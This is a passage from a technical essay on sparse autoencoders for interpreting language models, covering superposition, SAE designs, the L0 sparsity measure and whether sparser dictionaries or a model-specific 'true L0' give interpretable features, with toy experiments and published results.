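# How sparse a dictionary must be before its features count as interpretable

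## What sparsity means in a learned dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can name, such as a language, a famous bridge or a kind of programming error. Whoever trains the SAE decides how many directions count as "a few". Some dictionaries use about thirty at a time and others several hundred, and researchers disagree about whether any of these numbers is right and what would make it right.

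A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the natural first way to try to understand the model is to collect the passages on which each neuron fires and look for what they have in common.

### Superposition

The inputs that activate a single neuron often have nothing in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. They also cite an older example from an image model, a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic,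 while a monosemantic unit would respond to only one concept.

The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here is any property that the model itself represents, and a model can use far more features than it has neurons. The hypothesis is that it fits them in by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, which is a combination of many neurons. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for very many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Features stored this way interfere a little, but the interference is tolerable as long as only a few are active together, and most features are rare. Arabic script, for instance, accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the one-layer model's training data. Each neuron takes part in many directions, which is why its list of passages looks like a jumble.

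Sparse activation alone does not cure polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues trained language models whose neurons rarely fire, down to models in which only one neuron fires at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and the text contains four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model is always right about A and guesses among three options the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

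The calculation depends on the loss that language models minimise when they predict tokens. SAEs minimise squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues expected this to avoid the problem. That now looks too optimistic, at least for very sparse SAEs, because *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that squared error also rewards mixing in them.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

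An SAE leaves the language model as it is and tries to undo the superposition afterwards. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes a much longer vector $a$ with $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns $a$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$a = \sigma\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\right)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec}$$

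The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. The simplest version, the ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $a$ gives the amount of that direction in the current activation. Early work used "feature" both for these learned units and for whatever the language model represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned units latents, which leaves open whether a given latent has captured a feature.

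Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of tokens (about 8 billion in the 2023 study):

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(a)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on latent activity, weighted by the constant $\lambda$.

When $M$ is larger than $d$, one can write the same $x$ as a sum of dictionary directions in infinitely many ways, so the problem has no definite answer without a constraint of this kind. Requiring the sum to have very few terms narrows the choice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the token "Canada" as an example. Its activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", and the SAE has to find those directions without prior information that they exist.

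For a fixed dictionary size and training method, fewer active latents generally mean a larger reconstruction error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured this tradeoff on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to it. They scaled the error so that always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. For a dictionary of about a million latents, the formula gives an error of roughly 0.36 with 32 latents active and 0.28 with 128. Making the dictionary four times larger while keeping 32 latents active lowers the error only to about 0.32.

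Both extremes of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error are uninteresting. With as many active latents as the vector has entries, reconstruction is trivial. At the other extreme, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could fill the space with directions and reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent each, but it would have no structure worth studying. A good dictionary therefore needs more than low reconstruction error with few active latents.

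### L0, width and density

Three quantities describe how sparse a dictionary is. Its width, $M$, is the total number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active.

The three are tied together by counting. Adding up the densities of all the latents gives the average number active on a token, which is L0:

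$$L0 = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_M, \qquad \text{mean density} = \frac{L0}{M}$$

If a dictionary has 32,768 latents, the width that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in their main experiments, and 200 are active on an average token (an L0 of 200), the mean density is 200 / 32,768, or about 0.6%, so an average latent is active on about one token in 164. Doubling the width while holding L0 at 200 halves the mean density to about 0.3%, but the average number of active latents per token stays the same. "Sparser" can therefore mean either that fewer latents are active on each token or that each latent is active on fewer tokens, and it is worth checking which one a claim is about.

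Density also varies widely around the mean. In the SAEs of Gao and colleagues, the logarithm of density follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, and densities differ by orders of magnitude. The densest latents they found in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, have little to do with topics. One fires more and more towards the end of a passage and is active on about 40% of tokens. Another does the reverse (about 35%), a third marks the first token (about 30%), and a fourth marks repetitive text (about 20%). Together these four account for an average of 1.25 active latents per token, or about 4% of the 32 that a dictionary might allow.

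A latent that fires rarely is not necessarily interpretable. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire on about one token in ten million, and they could make sense of almost none of them. They could make sense of nearly all the latents in the denser cluster, which fire on around one token in a hundred thousand. They suspected that the rarer cluster was a by-product of SAE training and corresponded to nothing in the language model.

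### How each design sets L0

Common SAE designs use different rules for which latents stay on, so what the person training the SAE controls depends on the design.

The oldest method puts an L1 penalty on the latents, so $S(a)$ is the sum of their activations. This controls L0 only indirectly. One picks $\lambda$, trains, counts the active latents, and tries again if the count is unsuitable. The penalty also has a side effect called shrinkage. Consider a latent whose direction has length one and does not overlap with the others, and let $m$ be the activation that would reconstruct its share of $x$ exactly. Training minimises $(m - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = m - \lambda/2$. If $m$ is below $\lambda/2$, the latent stays off, as intended. If $m$ is above it, the latent comes on, but its activation is too low by $\lambda/2$. Gao and colleagues confirmed the bias by freezing the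 choice of active latents in trained SAEs and re-optimising only their values. The values went up on average in the L1-trained SAEs but not in SAEs of the next kind.

A TopK encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. This makes L0 exactly $k$ without a penalty term, and there is no shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets $k$ latents, whether its content is rich or trivial. Gao and colleagues listed this among the limitations of their method and suggested that it would be better to constrain the average L0.

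BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. During training it pools the values from a batch of $b$ tokens and keeps the $b \times k$ largest, whichever tokens they belong to. Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k$ is 2. The first token's values are 9, 7, 6 and 1, and the second's are 5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first token and 5 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5, which gives the first token three latents and the second only one. L0 averages 2 per token in both cases. Because BatchTopK constrains only this average, $k$ need not be a whole number. After training, a single fixed threshold for all latents replaces the selection within the batch, so the latents kept on one token no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

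JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) paired this with a penalty on the number of active latents, so each additional active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss. In the simple case above, a latent now comes on when $m^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, at its full value $m$. Because the count changes in jumps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly as a threshold moves, and they estimate that change from the tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Each threshold tends to settle where a latent that only just fires reduces the reconstruction error by $\lambda$. As with L1, L0 results from the choice of $\lambda$ rather than being set directly,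 but the active values are not shrunk.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also describes Gated SAEs, which choose the active latents separately from estimating their strength. It covers newer designs that predict from each input how many latents it needs. L0 can be measured for all of these, but two SAEs with the same L0 may distribute their activations quite differently.

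### Published values

The table below lists some reported sparsity figures. The rows from 2023 and 2024 concern language models that have since been superseded, but these dictionaries shaped which figures later researchers considered normal.

| Dictionary | Width | Reported L0 | Mean density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, 2023 (Bricken and colleagues) | 512 to 131,072 | in the hundreds for some trial runs | varies |
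| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024, smallest | 1,048,576 | under 300 | under 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024, largest | 33,554,432 | under 300 | under 0.001% |
| GPT-2 small, 2024 (Gao and colleagues) | 131,072 | 32 | 0.02% |
| GPT-4 family, comparison runs, 2024 (Gao and colleagues) | several | 32 and 128 | varies |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 (Lieberum and colleagues) | 16,384 to about 1 million | several levels at each site | varies |
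| Public SAEs on Neuronpedia, 2026 count (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | various | mostly under 100 | varies |

The figures for Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) report fewer than 300 active latents on an average token for all three of their dictionaries. That count was a by-product of the L1 coefficient, which they fixed at 5 after finding that a low loss at this setting tended to go with interpretable latents. They added that another coefficient might well work better. The table also somewhat understates the density of the largest dictionary, because about 65% of its latents were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Counting only the live latents, 300 active per token would be a mean density of about 0.0026%.

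Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's open collection of more than 2,000 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It includes several SAEs of differing sparsity for each place in a model, and the user picks one. Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard most of the SAEs there that have a published L0 as too sparse.

These numbers came from a training coefficient that seemed to work, a convenient power of two, or a preset list of options. None came from measuring how many latents a person can make sense of.

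### A readable latent and a readable token

"Interpretable" can mean that a person can understand a single latent, or that they can understand all the latents active on a single token. L0 bears on these two meanings differently.

For the first, one studies a latent across many texts. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which it fires, against 0.13% of tokens overall. The figure depends heavily on strength: when the latent is barely active, only a quarter of the tokens are Arabic, and when it is strongly active, 98% are. Forcing the latent to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. By any ordinary standard this latent has a meaning, whatever one makes of its weakest activations. (Scoring thousands of latents in this way calls for automation, usually by another language model.)

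For the second, the reader holds the token fixed and goes through the list of latents active on it. Bricken and colleagues built a separate display for this, showing every active latent on each token of 25 texts. Templeton and colleagues describe the activation at a token as "explained" (their quotation marks) by a small set of active latents. They also found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that almost anyone could label after a few examples. But on a token where it fires, it may be one of nearly 300 active latents, and a reader who wants to know what the model is representing there has to consider the others too.

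A token can be hard to interpret even when each of its active latents is readable. One reason is the number of activations to examine, which for a 64-token passage is 2,048 at an L0 of 32 and 12,800 at an L0 of 200. The active latents also give an incomplete description. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Finally, some latents have to be read together. Where the Arabic latent fails to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, a second Arabic latent fires instead. Someone who looked only at the first would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing Arabic at the prefix.

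## The view that sparser dictionaries are easier to understand

People who train SAEs often treat a low L0 as a stand-in for interpretability. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, called it a "pretty good proxy". The view has some merit whether interpretability means a readable latent or a readable token.

The argument for individual latents is that each one fires less often, on average, in a sparser dictionary of the same size. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, an average latent fires about 6,100 times in a million tokens at an L0 of 200, but fewer than 1,000 times at an L0 of 32. A description that has to fit fewer occurrences can be narrower, which makes it easier to state and check. Those occurrences may still have nothing in common, but there is less room for a mixture. The argument gets some support from Bloom's finding that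 latents active on more than one token in a hundred, or one in ten, are mostly hard to interpret, although they help reconstruction a great deal.

A lower L0 also removes weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent's stronger activations fit its description better than its weaker ones. A TopK encoder discards the smallest values first, so lowering $k$ removes the activations that fit each latent's description worst. Gao and colleagues list this as an advantage of TopK.

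For single tokens the argument is simply that 32 active latents take less time to read than 200.

Another argument for sparse dictionaries comes from Bricken and colleagues, who appeal to an old hypothesis that the variables behind natural data are sparse, since most things are absent from most situations. If a language model's features are also sparse, a sparse dictionary is more likely to match them. This argument supports making the dictionary about as sparse as the model's features, rather than as sparse as possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most dictionaries in use are already sparser than that.

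### Where the range of 20 to 200 came from

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight evaluations to more than 200 SAEs. They call an L0 of 20 to 200 the typical range and say that earlier work found the most interpretable latents there, citing Bricken and colleagues and the JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

The human scoring in the first of these was careful but small. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave up to 14 points based on his confidence in an interpretation, how well it fitted the tokens and the effects on the model's predictions, and how specific it was. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest activations, so Jermyn rated 412 groups of examples from the whole range of strengths, across 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for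 the latents and 0 for the neurons, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis for a typical neuron.

The comparison between latents and neurons is good evidence that a sparse dictionary is easier to read than the neurons it replaces, but it does not show which L0 is best, because it did not compare dictionaries of different sparsity. Bricken and colleagues chose among dictionaries by considering whether the latents seemed interpretable on inspection, how their densities were distributed, how large the reconstruction error was, and what had worked on toy models with known features. They had hoped to find a single objective measure but did not. The sparsity-reconstruction curve could not supply one either. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the curve was smooth, with no bend to suggest a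 sensible place to stop.

Bloom trained one dictionary of about 25,000 latents for each of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, and L0 ranged from 12 to 71. Part of that spread was accidental, because Bloom used the same L1 coefficient for every layer. Activations grow larger in later layers, and the reconstruction error grows with the square of their size while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the later layers had a weaker push towards sparsity. Spot checks suggested that the denser dictionaries were still interpretable, so Bloom decided to tolerate a much higher L0 than had previously seemed ideal, but said it was unclear what the right number should be.

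The range has since become a convention. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing any new SAE design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. Their own tests went up to 1,000, and they report that a lower L0 often improves readability.

An older result is a reason for caution about assuming that features keep getting easier to understand as a dictionary gets sparser. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced keeping only the $k$ largest values and tried it on images of handwritten digits. With $k$ at 100, the units learned small, local fragments of strokes. At 40, the strokes were longer, which suited a simple classifier better. At 10, the features were too global to be useful. The intermediate value worked best, though Makhzani and Frey judged this by classification accuracy and not by whether people could understand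 the features.

### Explaining latents with token patterns

Gao and colleagues tested this view more directly by varying both the width and the number of active latents in dictionaries for GPT-2 small. They wanted to avoid a known fault in automated interpretability scores that depend mainly on recall, which is that overly broad descriptions score well. For example, if a latent fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the description "the word stop" has perfect recall because it covers every case in which the latent fires. Its precision is poor because it also covers many cases in which the latent is silent. The fault gets worse as latents become rarer and more specific.

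Measuring precision for English descriptions was too expensive at the time, so Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent by short token patterns, or n-grams.

1. Take up to 16 random passages on which the latent fires, and shorten each from the left until only the shortest ending remains that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more. For the latent above, one passage might shrink to "don't stop".
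2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill.
3. Insert padding at the beginning to find out whether the latent depends on absolute position in the text.
4. Combine the resulting patterns into one explanation, which predicts that the latent fires wherever a pattern matches.

Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the patterns match, which Gao and colleagues estimated on another 16 activating passages. Precision is the share of matches on which the latent fires. One latent they show has a precision of 0.97 but a recall of 0.56. For another, both are about 0.05, so the patterns describe almost none of its behavior.

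The general result favors sparsity. Latents were easiest to explain in dictionaries with more latents in total and fewer active at a time.

The one exception was that dictionaries with only 2,048 latents, 512 of them active on each token, also scored well. The average latent in these dictionaries is active on 25% of tokens, and many are active much more often. If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, the explanation "it always fires" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9. For an average latent in a dictionary of 131,072 with 32 active, the same explanation would have a precision of about 0.0002. The dense latents scored well because precision and recall measure only whether a latent is active, not how strongly, which left almost nothing to predict. When Gao and colleagues inspected these latents, they found them noticeably less interpretable. They suspect that as $k$ approaches the number of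 entries in the activation vector (768 in GPT-2 small), the SAE increasingly uses, on nearly every token, the few directions that explain the most variance. The exception is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the score than of a flaw in the view that sparser dictionaries are easier to understand.

A sparser dictionary also reconstructs less, so its latents may have tidy explanations while leaving out more of what the model is doing. Gao and colleagues tested for this. They replaced each latent's real activation with the value that its n-gram explanation predicted, passed the result through the decoder, put it back into GPT-2, and measured how well GPT-2 then predicted text. Larger and sparser dictionaries still did better. I think this is the best single piece of evidence for the view, because the test penalizes missing content as well as bad explanations.

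This evidence is still limited to n-gram explanations, which can express only very simple patterns. A latent that fires on sarcasm in any wording would score badly even if its meaning were obvious to a person. With width and L0 held fixed, latents from GPT-2's early layers were easier to explain this way than latents from later layers, although the later ones were better at picking out labelled concepts such as sentiment. The score seems to measure, in part, how closely a latent tracks the specific wording of the text. It also depends on more than L0. At the same width and a similar L0, TopK dictionaries had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU dictionaries and over 0.9 times the precision.

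A latent can also be easy to describe without revealing anything about the language model. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their one-layer model with randomly shuffled weights. Many of its latents fired only on one particular token. These were so easy to describe that the dictionary's median automated score was higher than that of the dictionary trained on the real model. The real model's dictionary did better under human scoring, partly because latents earned points for sensible effects on the model's output, which the shuffled model's latents did not have.

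### Imposing sparsity in 2026 experiments

Two studies from 2026 asked what happens when researchers add sparsity on purpose.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built sparsity into the language model itself, without an SAE. They trained small five-layer models on simple children's stories and let only the $K$ most active neurons in each layer fire. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and a $K$ of 8. To score it, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 random neurons from the examples that activated it most strongly, then use the description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

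| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8,192 neurons active | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Same width, no limit | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Same prediction loss, no limit | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Narrowest model, no limit | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

The most important row is the second, which shows that widening the model without limiting the active neurons raises the score a little, from 0.565 to 0.667. The limit accounts for the rest of the increase. There were also fewer neurons to interpret. For 15 further prompts, Korznikov and colleagues looked for the smallest group of neurons that could reproduce the model's prediction by itself, and the median group had 12. According to their fitted formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 doesn't reduce accuracy if the layers become about 2.3 times wider.

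This appears to conflict with the finding of Bricken and colleagues that neurons stay polysemantic even when only one fires at a time, but the two may be compatible. In the one-neuron calculation, mixing features helps because there are too few neurons to give each feature its own, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough for children's stories. This is a guess, and a score of 0.866 still leaves room for some mixing. The larger limitation is that Korznikov and colleagues trained models at $K$ values of 8, 16, 32 and 64 but reported interpretability only for 8 and for no limit. Their result shows that a strict limit is better than none, but not whether 8 is better than 64.

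In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) varied the number of active latents, $k$. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models, using two image collections and setting $k$ to 32, 64 or 128. They also tested two penalties that act before the TopK selection. The first shrinks the values of latents that are not selected for a given image, which ordinary TopK training leaves unconstrained. The second concentrates the values on fewer latents, using a ratio that does not depend on their overall size. Their monosemanticity score measures the similarity among the images that most strongly activate a latent. The table gives the mean scores, and its last column shows the results with the first penalty.

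| Image model and collection | $k$ = 32 | $k$ = 64 | $k$ = 128 | $k$ = 64 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.424 | 0.505 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.386 | 0.360 | 0.424 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.591 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.239 | 0.155 | 0.309 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.091 | 0.217 |

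The plain scores fall in every row as $k$ rises, as the view predicts, but the fall ranges from about 4% for SigLIP2 on ImageNet to more than half for ViT. The last column gives more reason to doubt L0 as a guide. In five of the six rows, a dictionary with 64 active latents and the penalty scores higher than a plain one with 32, and it also reconstructs the data better. The second penalty brought smaller gains, and almost none for SigLIP2 on ImageNet. L0 was evidently not the main factor holding the scores down.

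Jacquier and colleagues confirmed the pattern with class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet category. For CLIP, purity falls from 0.220 at a $k$ of 32 to 0.103 at 128. Some of that fall occurs simply because latents fire on more images at a higher $k$. They measured purity on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images in each category. At a $k$ of 32, an average latent fires on about 195 of the 50,000 images, so its purity cannot exceed 26%. At 128 it fires on about 780, which lowers the ceiling to 6%. (The reported mean can be higher than this ceiling because many latents fire on fewer images than average.) Purity therefore tends to rise when latents fire on fewer images, whether or not they have become any clearer. The gains from the penalties at a fixed $k$ are more informative, because the average density stays nearly the same.

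The SAE's sparsity during training also matters. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) reports that lowering $k$ after training an ordinary TopK SAE at $k = 128$ makes more of its latents almost stop firing than in an SAE trained for all the sparsity levels at once.

### One active latent per token

If sparser were always better, the best dictionary would have an L0 of 1. With unlimited width, that dictionary would have no structure, a problem that both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues warn about.

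A dictionary can be as sparse as possible and still be only a copy of the data. Suppose we rescale 8 billion activation vectors to length one and give each its own latent, pointing in the same direction as the vector. The encoder takes the dot product of an incoming vector with every latent. The result is 1 for the vector's own latent and less than 1 for any other, so a TopK encoder with a $k$ of 1 always selects the right one, and the reconstruction error is zero. Each latent fires on a single token, and the passage that token came from describes it perfectly. But "Canada" in one sentence and "Canada" in the next have different latents, and nothing in the code indicates that they are related.

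A dictionary can become sparser by giving combinations of features their own latents, but this can make it harder to understand. Suppose a text uses 100 common words in 50 subjects. A dictionary with a latent for each word and each subject has 150 latents, with two active at a time. A dictionary with a latent for every combination, such as "the" in physics, has 5,000, with one active at a time. The second has half the L0 and narrower latents, but a reader who wants to know how the model represents physics has to find and compare 100 of them. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, and they worried that the L1 penalty might be pushing too far towards sparsity. They also thought that the model itself represented some of these combinations. A model with a single representation of "the in physics"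 can predict the next noun more sharply than one that adds separate predictions from "the" and from physics.

The limiting case shows that sparsity is not sufficient for interpretability, even with perfect reconstruction, but it does not refute comparisons between dictionaries of the same finite width. With 32,768 latents and one active, very many different activations would have to share each latent, and the error would be large. Makhzani and Frey saw the beginnings of this at a $k$ of 15, when some units became tied early in training to whole groups of digit images and others went unused. They had to start at a $k$ of 100 and lower it gradually. For dictionaries of equal width with tens or hundreds of active latents, it is still reasonable to expect the sparser one to have latents that are easier to describe. The n-gram result is harder to use when width changes too, because having more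 latents in total and fewer active ones also moves a dictionary toward a copy of the data. A better score could then come from cleaner features or from latents that each cover fewer contexts, and precision and recall do not distinguish the two.

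## The view that each model has one correct level of sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the true L0, which is the average number of the model's own features active on a token. An SAE trained below or above this value learns latents that blend several features, though for different reasons. This contradicts the usual assumption of people who argue for sparser or denser dictionaries, that changing L0 alters how many latents are active and how much the SAE leaves out but does not much change what the latents represent.

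High readability scores for sparse dictionaries do not answer this argument, because a blend of features can have a perfectly clear description.

### Two features and one active latent

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a language model has one feature for French and another for legal text. Their directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each feature is either off or on at a strength of one. Both features are on for 20% of tokens (French legal text), only the legal feature is on for another 20%, and only the French feature is on for 30%. The dictionary has two latents, but only one may be active on each token, at whatever strength gives the best reconstruction.

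In the correct dictionary, each latent points along one feature. The SAE reconstructs every token perfectly except in French legal text, where it must leave out one of the two features. This gives a squared error of 1 on 20% of tokens, so the average error is 0.20.

Now tilt the legal latent by an angle $t$ towards French. On French legal text this latent becomes the better match, and the error there falls from 1 to $1 - \sin 2t$. On other legal text the latent adds some French that does not belong there, for an error of $\sin^2 t$. Other French text still has its own latent, so its error stays at zero. If $q$ is the share of tokens with both features and $r$ the share with the legal feature alone, the average error is

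$$E(t) = q\,(1 - \sin 2t) + r \sin^2 t$$

For a small tilt, the first term falls by about $2qt$ and the second rises by about $rt^2$. Since the square of a small number is much smaller than the number itself, a small enough tilt always lowers the error, however rare French legal text is. With $q$ and $r$ both at 0.2, a tilt of 6 degrees lowers the error to about 0.16. The best tilt is about 32 degrees, where the error is about 0.076.

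At that tilt the legal latent activates at about 1.38 on French legal text and 0.85 on other legal text. Anyone who looked only at its strongest examples would give it the clear label "French legal text", but the model in the example has no such feature.

### Experiments with known features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check a dictionary against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore generated artificial activations from features they chose themselves. Each activation is the sum of the features that are on, at slightly varying strengths, and all the feature directions are perpendicular. They trained SAEs with as many latents as features on 15 million of these activations. Most of the SAEs used BatchTopK, so L0 did not have to be a whole number.

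Their smallest experiment has five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another SAE at the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0 but none of the other three.

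When they made the correlation negative, the same four latents took on a negative amount of feature 0. With no correlation there was no mixing, and stronger correlations in either direction produced more of it. Lowering L0 further also increased the mixing, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. An SAE's latents can therefore be badly wrong when its L0 is only about 15% too low, at least in a model this small.

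The negative components may matter most in practice, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear together. They suspect that this helps to explain the disappointing results of steering, in which researchers push a model's activations along a latent's direction to change its behavior. Steering with such a latent changes several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occurred in training, and the negative of a feature may not mean anything to the model.

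A larger experiment has 50 features with randomly generated correlations and a true L0 of 11. Their earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, describes a mid-sized one with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. The table summarizes all three.

| Features | True L0 | L0 in training | Latents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | four of the five blended with feature 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | all correct |
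| 20 | 5 | 3 | blending everywhere, latents for the commoner features unrecognizable |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | feature 0 blended into all the other latents |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | all correct |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | some slightly wrong |
| 20 | 5 | 8 | most completely wrong |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | every latent affected |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | all correct |
| 50 | 11 | 18 | some blended, many correct |

The blending at low L0 comes from the training objective itself, under which the wrong dictionary scores better than the correct one, so better optimization would not prevent it. For the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an average of 5 latents per sample. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE they had trained at an L0 of 5. On the 20-feature data, the correct dictionary had an error of 0.53 when limited to 4 active latents, and the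 blended one had an error of 0.42.

They repeated the 50-feature experiment with JumpReLU SAEs. Over a wide range of penalty weights, L0 settled close to 11, although no one had set it to that value. They attribute this to the training method. The data probably contributed too, since artificial features are either clearly on or clearly off, and many thresholds separate the two states equally well. Features in a language model may not be so clearly on or off.

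### Damage above the true L0

When L0 is too high, blending features no longer reduces the error, but many dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, and training can end at any of them. In the extreme case of two features and two latents that are both active on every token, any two different directions can reconstruct the data perfectly, given suitable offsets. The forum post reports none of the systematic blending seen at low L0. It also reports that too high an L0 most harms the latents for rare features, while too low an L0 most harms those for common features.

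The evidence of harm is less consistent for a high L0 than for a low one. In the 50-feature experiment, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, more than 1.5 times the true value, but none were correct at an L0 of 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe an L0 that is too low as "perhaps even worse" than one that is too high.

Other toy experiments differ on how much recovery falls when $k$ exceeds the correct value. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents recovered every true feature at a $k$ of 32 and about 93% of them at 64. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), recovery fell from 1.00 at a $k$ of 4 to 0.53 at 6, 0.23 at 9 and 0.11 at 13. How far $k$ can exceed the correct value before recovery drops sharply seems to depend on the data and the dictionary, and these results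 give no rule for predicting it.

The forum post also describes training a single SAE on two errors at once, one computed with 4 active latents and the other with 8, on the data whose true L0 is about 5. With equal weights, the SAE still obviously blended features. When the error at 8 counted twenty times as much, the SAE recovered all the features. This suggests that one might not need to know the true L0 exactly, as long as the two values lie on either side of it. But twenty was recognizable as a good weight only because the true features were known.

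### What the theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support the experiments with two theorems about a simplified SAE that uses the same directions to encode and decode and has no offsets. The simpler theorem covers two perpendicular features and one active latent, as in the French and legal example. In their own worked case, the two features occur together on 40% of inputs, and one of them occurs alone on another 40%. Tilting that feature's latent toward the other feature by about 34 degrees reduces the error from 0.40 to about 0.154.

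The more general theorem allows any number of perpendicular features and any $k$. It starts from the correct dictionary and tilts latent $i$ slightly towards another feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. The effect depends on the input:

1. If latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ has missed the cut, the tilt recovers some of the missing feature. The error falls by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features.
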